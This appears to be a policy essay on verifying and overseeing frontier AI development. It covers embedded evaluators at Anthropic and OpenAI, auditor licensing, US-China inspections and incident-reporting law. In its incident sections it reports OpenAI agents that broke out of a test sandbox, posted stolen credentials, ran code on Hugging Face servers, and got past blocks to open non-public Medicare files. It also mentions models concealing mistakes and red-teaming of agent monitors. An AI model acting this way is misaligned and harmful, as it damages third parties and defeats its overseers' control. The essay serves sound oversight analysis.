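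Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that even a few days might be too slow once AI systems do most of the research. An intelligence explosion could be over by then, or the cheat could have copied its weights and best ideas to another site. A developer might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. The objection is strongest against a cap that starts late, when research is already largely automated. An earlier cap would give auditors more time to respond and find faults in their equipment.

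Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes one such trial. The company, which sells verification technology, wants to run monitoring devices alongside live work on 16 H100s, estimate computation from power use and have attackers try to defeat the system. It promises to publish the failures, which would make the results more convincing despite its commercial interest. Sixteen chips should be enough to expose flaws in the devices, but not to show whether they can pick out one training run among the thousands of chips in a working data centre.

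## Outside inspectors in AI companies, and who licenses them

Compute logs and power readings can show that a company ran a job, but often not why. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, can ask staff for the reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators and called on governments to make other frontier developers do the same. Embedding evaluators is the first of three steps he proposed for pacing AI, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide.

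The evaluators would mainly check whether a company keeps its own safety rules and commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, because a model can misbehave during training or internal use, long before pre-release tests.

### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

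On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had let in six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

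METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was withheld. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR seems to have negotiated well.

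Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

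If METR's staff found a dangerous training run at Anthropic, they could warn the company and then put pressure on it by warning the public, but Anthropic would decide whether to stop the run.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

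- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

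Apollo's terms are a good example of how far these pilots are from Anthropic's arrangement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | Only for agreed models, periods and questions; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees only, unless OpenAI agrees to others |
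| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Anything, for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| Publication | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact the supporting evidence |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

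By late November, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is mainly what Amodei wanted evaluators to do. The limits on conversations are also a serious weakness. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo with a concern, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). A worried employee will probably keep quiet. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information with outsiders, and they also regard the pilots as a retreat from the promise. They have a grievance against the company, but they know how it handles such requests.

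OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of starting with pilots, but it doesn't adequately explain why the access is so narrow, since Anthropic gave METR far broader access a month earlier without any agreed standards.

### The White House Accord

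According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI instead links the pilots to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review compliance.

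The pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord, which requires much less than Altman demanded of himself. Under the Accord, a company can have its safety controls assessed without giving the assessors desks or company laptops. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that hired a deferential auditor, or none at all, would risk only embarrassment and the president's disapproval.

### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving

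On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study so far of work inside a frontier developer. The study began before Amodei's commitment and is separate from it. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the acceleration came from using AI to do AI research, and whether any bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

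The equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the study at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive and excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

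METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

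The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Access to unreleased models also made a difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. An earlier Anthropic estimate that left out the newest models was 1.7. An outsider who looked only at released models could reasonably have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed.

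METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI would contribute about 40% of the company's current progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

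In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that its newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Employees told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

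METR found no significant bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident in this finding. It also warns that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

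A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), deals more directly with whether Anthropic kept its own rules. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What a redacted report can establish

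Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report, a much broader right than it has with METR's embedded team. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

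Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the evidence could help other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish adds that the evidence is also commercially sensitive, and accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The safety argument has some force, because if METR is right about what drives the acceleration, a full account would help any company trying to catch up.

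Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's test scores have been rising faster, because even the least favourable analysis shows some acceleration. The size of that acceleration is much less certain. The claims about AI's share and bottlenecks depend mostly on METR's judgement, since Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind them. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

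That judgement deserves some trust because METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own beliefs. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but this is weaker support than it seems, because rapid progress strengthens Amodei's case for pacing and may also appeal to investors as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. METR's right to disclose redactions is also an incomplete protection, since readers would know that evidence is missing but could still get a lopsided picture from what remains.

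The best argument for access like METR's comes from an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would have imagined a figure well below two.

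METR's full report is about 100 pages long. A second evaluator, or cleared government officials, could read it without making it public and say whether they agree. This would be the simplest way to check METR's judgement while keeping Anthropic's secrets. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report.

Even with good access, METR took twelve weeks from arrival to publication. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 24 weeks. One advantage of permanent access is that a team always in the building could warn people sooner.

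### Accreditation, payment and losing a licence

For now, AI companies choose their own inspectors. Anthropic requires them to be competent and independent, so they cannot own its shares or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, as its *Featured Research* page states, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR can therefore work without the companies' money, but it still needs their permission, and a company that disliked its findings could presumably decline to invite it back.

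In Illinois, SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028, which will create steady demand for auditors. AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, would make auditors enrol with a state agency and pay a fee before carrying out AI audits that state law requires. The agency would publish the list of auditors and accept reports of misconduct. With a registry like this, the public can find out who an auditor is and where to complain, but enrolment is little evidence that the auditor is skilled.

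Under the 2025 text of SB 813, another California bill, the attorney general would approve private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could withdraw approval if an organisation lost its independence, ignored its own plan or used outdated methods, or if a model it had certified caused serious harm. The legal defence gives developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

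That incentive is a familiar problem in auditing, where the client usually chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could avoid it by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a levy on all frontier developers. Auditors should be able to lose their licences for reasons such as false reports, hidden financial interests and leaks, but never for an unwelcome conclusion. They also need a right of appeal, or a company with influence over the regulator could get a critical auditor's licence revoked.

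Anthropic (2026) treats evaluator licensing as a federal task. Its June framework would let a federal law override state rules on licensing but leave states free to regulate much else. *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports, and that governments and industry set standards and ensure funding. One national licence would spare auditors from qualifying separately in each state, but a low federal standard could displace a stricter one in Illinois or California. The framework would leave the states' powers intact if there were no strong federal law, so its effect on state rules depends heavily on what counts as strong.

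### The comparison with banks

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. American bank examiners get their authority from the law, so a bank can neither choose them nor send them away, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. METR works inside a company only with the company's permission and cannot order it to change anything. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential, so embedded evaluators are better placed to inform the public.

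METR's team of six is also much smaller than the teams that examine large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks have resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. METR's six would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

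His objection is right about rare breaches but less convincing about common ones. Suppose Anthropic makes 1,000 safety-related decisions in 13 weeks, and each of the six evaluators can check two a week, chosen at random. Together they check 156, or about 16%. If the company breaks its rules once, they have a 16% chance of examining that decision. If it breaks them ten times, the chance that they examine at least one breach is 1 − 0.844^10, or about 82%. A small team can thus detect repeated breaches but will usually miss a single one unless an employee tells them where to look, which is another reason it matters so much that evaluators can talk freely with staff.

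Small teams have also produced useful results. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses. But few people can do this work. METR now works inside both companies, and if each of the Accord's six signatories wanted a team of six, they would need 36 people who understand frontier AI and have no stake in it, most of whom could earn far more by building it.

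Long contact can also make inspectors too sympathetic to the people they inspect, a problem known as capture. In banking, the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Rotating inspectors between companies, and barring them from taking jobs at companies they have just inspected, would reduce the risk, but both rules would worsen the shortage of inspectors.

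METR's record so far shows little sign of capture. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but the chance of a later sale gives it a reason to stay on good terms with its client.

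Evaluators can also leak what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material. In 2026, attackers still stole an access key for public models and, in a second incident, probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an obvious target, and it will need stronger defences as its access grows.

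### Inspectors from rival states

According to The Indian Express, Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argue that the United States and China could solve this problem by sending inspectors into each other's AI companies, which they call whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would have access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and compute records. They would question employees and use AI systems to search the records for signs of forbidden work.

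Outside inspectors would allow much finer rules than the chip limits in the MIRI treaty. They could check how long AI agents work without supervision, how much compute a company devotes to its own use of its models, and which skills its training data are meant to improve. They could start with the largest computing jobs. Choussat and Khoja point out that companies already keep most of the necessary records, so inspections could begin without years of research into secure chips.

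The obvious drawback of outside inspectors is the loss of secrecy, though Choussat and Khoja argue that little would be lost. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide channels. Even if companies stopped this, a foreign state could still bribe or coerce employees, hack into networks or tamper with hardware before delivery. Even without inspectors, a rival would soon learn the methods of a country that tried to race ahead.

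This is convincing for ideas that a few people can remember, but less so for the rest. An inspector with access to all the code and messages would have a complete and current record, whereas a spy usually gets fragments, late and at some risk. Anthropic will not show its models' architecture even to METR, an evaluator it chose, so it would surely resist showing it to Chinese officials. If China is six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, full access could remove most of the American lead in methods, though not in chips. Those secrets would be worth less during a halt, when neither side could use them to train a better model, but they would regain their value as soon as the agreement collapsed.

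Choussat and Khoja draw on nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Inspecting an AI company could reveal more about how to build the technology than counting warheads, which reveals little, because a training log can be close to a set of instructions.

Inspectors inside known companies would also miss projects hidden elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for these with chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data, much as MIRI does. If one government expelled the inspectors, the other could respond with export controls or sabotage, which would bring back the dangers of deterrence.

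IFP recommends that the United States take a milder first step by using its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. For example, the two countries could let each other's inspectors practise by looking for a planted violation in the records of an old model whose methods are already widely known. This would test whether the inspectors can find violations, while revealing little that either country could use.

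## Reporting incidents: the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches of 2026

Inspectors will miss many incidents, so outsiders also depend on AI companies to report what goes wrong. Two breaches in 2026 show how slow that reporting can be. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases the agents were trying to complete tasks OpenAI had set them, and nobody had asked them to break into anything.

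### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and kept the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents exploit a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplies software to the sandbox, and reach the internet |
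| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posts them on a message board the agents have improvised |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion has affected its own data |
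| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so the company probably noticed the break-in two to five days after it began. Hugging Face recognised the intruder as an AI agent system but did not know whose it was. OpenAI found out while cleaning up its own network. It discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked for them to be cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

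OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in on 11 July to notice its own role, and told Hugging Face the same day it noticed. Nine days understates how long OpenAI had to catch the problem, because its staff had seen warning signs well before 11 July. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool caught agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

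The first of these signs came 46 days before the break-in, and the alert of 27 June came 14 days before it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July, so the information had not spread far enough even inside the company. All three missed opportunities fall outside the period that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine, which was 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

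### The Medicare breach

In the Medicare breach, an OpenAI researcher had given an agent the harmless task of finding out about public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It got around repeated blocks and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

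The fullest timeline comes from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of past tests. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public.

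Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September and the public on 24 September.

Splitting the delays into stages shows how different the two cases were. The table uses Australian dates for Medicare.

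| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From break-in to OpenAI noticing its role | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| From noticing to telling the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From telling the victim to telling the public | 1 day | 14 days |
| **Total** | **10 days** | **97 days** |

Most coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, put the time from breach to notification at 84 days. That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the notification. Using either country's dates for both gives 83 days.

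The flaw remained exploitable for 88 days, and for about a third of that time OpenAI knew about it and the portal's owner did not. Better monitoring would have shortened the time before OpenAI learned of the flaw, but the delay in telling the owner was a choice. OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

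That is a weak excuse for waiting four weeks. Hugging Face published its first notice while it was still working out the damage. It later corrected details such as the length of the attack and the description of the datasets, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The extra time did not make OpenAI's email reliable either. OpenAI reported in the email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but acknowledged in its apology of 28 September that the model had retrieved some, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, has since accepted the point, telling an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

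### What the law required

Three laws require frontier developers to report incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The AI Act sets no reporting deadline in days for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed does.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Largely follows California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
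| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
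| Made public | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force during the breaches | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, but fines only possible from 2 August 2026 |

The Medicare breach probably falls outside all three laws. It injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and involved evading the Australian government's controls more than OpenAI's. The European duties also apply only to models on the EU market, and this one was internal. If the laws had applied and their deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have missed all three: 15 August in New York, 17 August under the European code and 27 August in California. None of the laws requires a developer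 to warn the organisation its AI has broken into, so even a report made on time would have gone only to officials in New York, Brussels or Sacramento.

The Hugging Face attack is more likely to count as a reportable incident in California, because the agents defeated OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI could still argue that the agents had not deceived it, or that the attack did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the law applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the attack, which it had made public two weeks before that deadline. The European code may also have applied, because a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, took part in the attack, though the research model that did most of the damage was not intended for release.

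### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline only helps if the countdown starts early enough. The table shows when two of the deadlines would fall in the Hugging Face case, counting from three possible starting points.

| Clock starts with | 72 hours end on | 15 days end on |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about agents scanning the network, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Discovery that someone controls Artifactory, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
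| OpenAI linking its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

A report due 72 hours after the first alert would have reached officials 11 days before the break-in. If the deadlines were counted from the last starting point, both would have fallen after the attack ended.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they learned of it or had enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's summary, the version she signed counts from when the company determines that an incident occurred, which gives the company a reason to delay that determination. Reasonable belief is the better test because a prosecutor can check it against dated alerts and messages.

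Starting the reporting deadline early does not help, however, if the law does not cover near misses. On 27 June, nobody outside OpenAI had suffered harm. The 2025 bill also counted as incidents a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That definition would have been more likely to cover the June alert, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much harm could have followed.

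The sensible compromise is a short early warning followed by a fuller report. The European code works this way. After the initial report, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

OpenAI introduced its own voluntary deadlines on 16 September. It aims to publish simple cases of misbehaving models within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including many that affect outsiders, have no fixed deadline, but OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, but the Medicare case would have counted as complex and had no fixed deadline. These priorities are backwards, because an outsider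 with an unrepaired flaw needs to hear about it sooner than anyone, even if the full public account has to wait.

The first six reports under the framework were also slow. In one case, a model broke rules on 15 May while looking for revenue data, and OpenAI discovered it ten days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. OpenAI published the incident 114 days after that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late.

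### What a report can set off

The most immediate use of a report is to let others protect themselves. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, so that JFrog could repair the software for other customers. People in computer security have long had a custom of reporting flaws to whoever can fix them, but OpenAI says there is no industry-wide standard for disclosing misbehaviour by AI models.

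A report can also start an investigation. Hugging Face reported its breach to the police before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce, a forensic investigation and a review of whether OpenAI had broken the law. The findings will inform AI safety legislation that the government plans for 2027. The taskforce will also examine why government systems failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

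Incident reports are much less likely to stop a model from being trained or used. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but these were its own decisions. An incident report under the California or New York law does not give officials the power to halt a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, though that power would not necessarily cover a model the company uses only internally.

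### Lessons from aviation

American aviation uses separate channels for accidents and near misses. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB investigates the causes. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates airlines and can ground aircraft. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the model's second fatal crash in five months.

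Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report smaller problems to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about hazards. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, partly because reporting gives pilots some protection and NASA has no power to punish them.

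No organization plays NASA's role for AI. A similar body could take reports directly from engineers, including the on-call staff who saw the June alert, and look for patterns across companies. Aviation investigators usually learn of the worst failures even when nobody reports them, because a crash is hard to hide, but an AI agent can break into a website without the site's owner noticing.

### Why companies stay silent

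A company that reports a breach may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Computer intrusion is a crime in Australia, and according to Antena 3, OpenAI's lawyers helped draft the September email. Immunity could make companies more forthcoming, but blanket immunity would excuse careless testing. Aviation has a better approach, which protects people who promptly report honest mistakes and keeps full penalties for concealment.

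Those penalties have to be large enough to make silence more expensive than disclosure. Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million in business if it discloses an incident, and thinks there is a 20% chance of being found out if it doesn't. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of only $200,000, so silence is much cheaper. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which has an expected cost of $120 million at the same odds. These figures leave out the damage to a company's reputation from being caught, which may deter a frontier developer more than either American fine.

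A legal duty does not guarantee prompt reporting, either. Services Australia must report its serious data breaches to Australia's privacy regulator. An audit found that it reported 117 of 165 (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days were fairly quick by comparison. Prompt reporting needs an authority that checks the dates and punishes lateness.

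### Too many reports, and incidents nobody finds

If lawmakers respond by requiring companies to report everything, the serious cases could get lost. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If one run in a million involved something unauthorised, every billion runs would produce 1,000 cases, and at two working days each, those would take eight people about a year. The Medicare email was important, but it arrived in a busy inbox that often receives hoaxes, and officials initially rated the incident as low in impact.

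For common, minor misbehaviour, a regulator can learn more from rates than from thousands of individual reports. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored included instructions for the model to do things such as conceal mistakes. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 0.27%. Individual reports should be for cases where an agent reaches an outside system, defeats a security control or hides what it did.

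Undetected incidents are a harder problem. Every deadline above starts when the developer learns something, so a company can avoid having to report by not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a different attack made it search old records, and it is now reviewing tests back to November 2025. Regulators could require regular searches of agent logs. If a company searched every 30 days and each search caught everything, it would find incidents after 15 days on average, compared with the 54 days it may have taken to find the Medicare breach.

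Regulators could also compare reports from developers with reports from victims to estimate how many incidents neither group has reported. Suppose developers report 40 break-ins, victims report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported half of the victims' cases. If they have also reported half of all cases, the true total is 40 ÷ 0.5, or 80, of which 30 are on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous attacks such as the one on Hugging Face are more likely to appear on both lists. Agencies could use California's confidential reports and Europe's for this comparison only if they shared them and also collected reports from victims.

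### The US–China channel

A late report can be dangerous when an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's systems. Chinese officials who found an American agent in a ministry's network might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

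Such a channel could let the United States explain an accident before China retaliates. A government could also use it to pass off a real attack as an accident. China would therefore have reason to ask for technical evidence, such as the agent's logs, which the company might not want to share.

The channel also depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. In September, OpenAI was still working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government. If the June agent had entered a Chinese health portal and OpenAI had taken as long to report it, the US government could have had nothing to pass on for 83 days.

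## Shutting systems down: the company pauses and state-ordered suspensions of 2026

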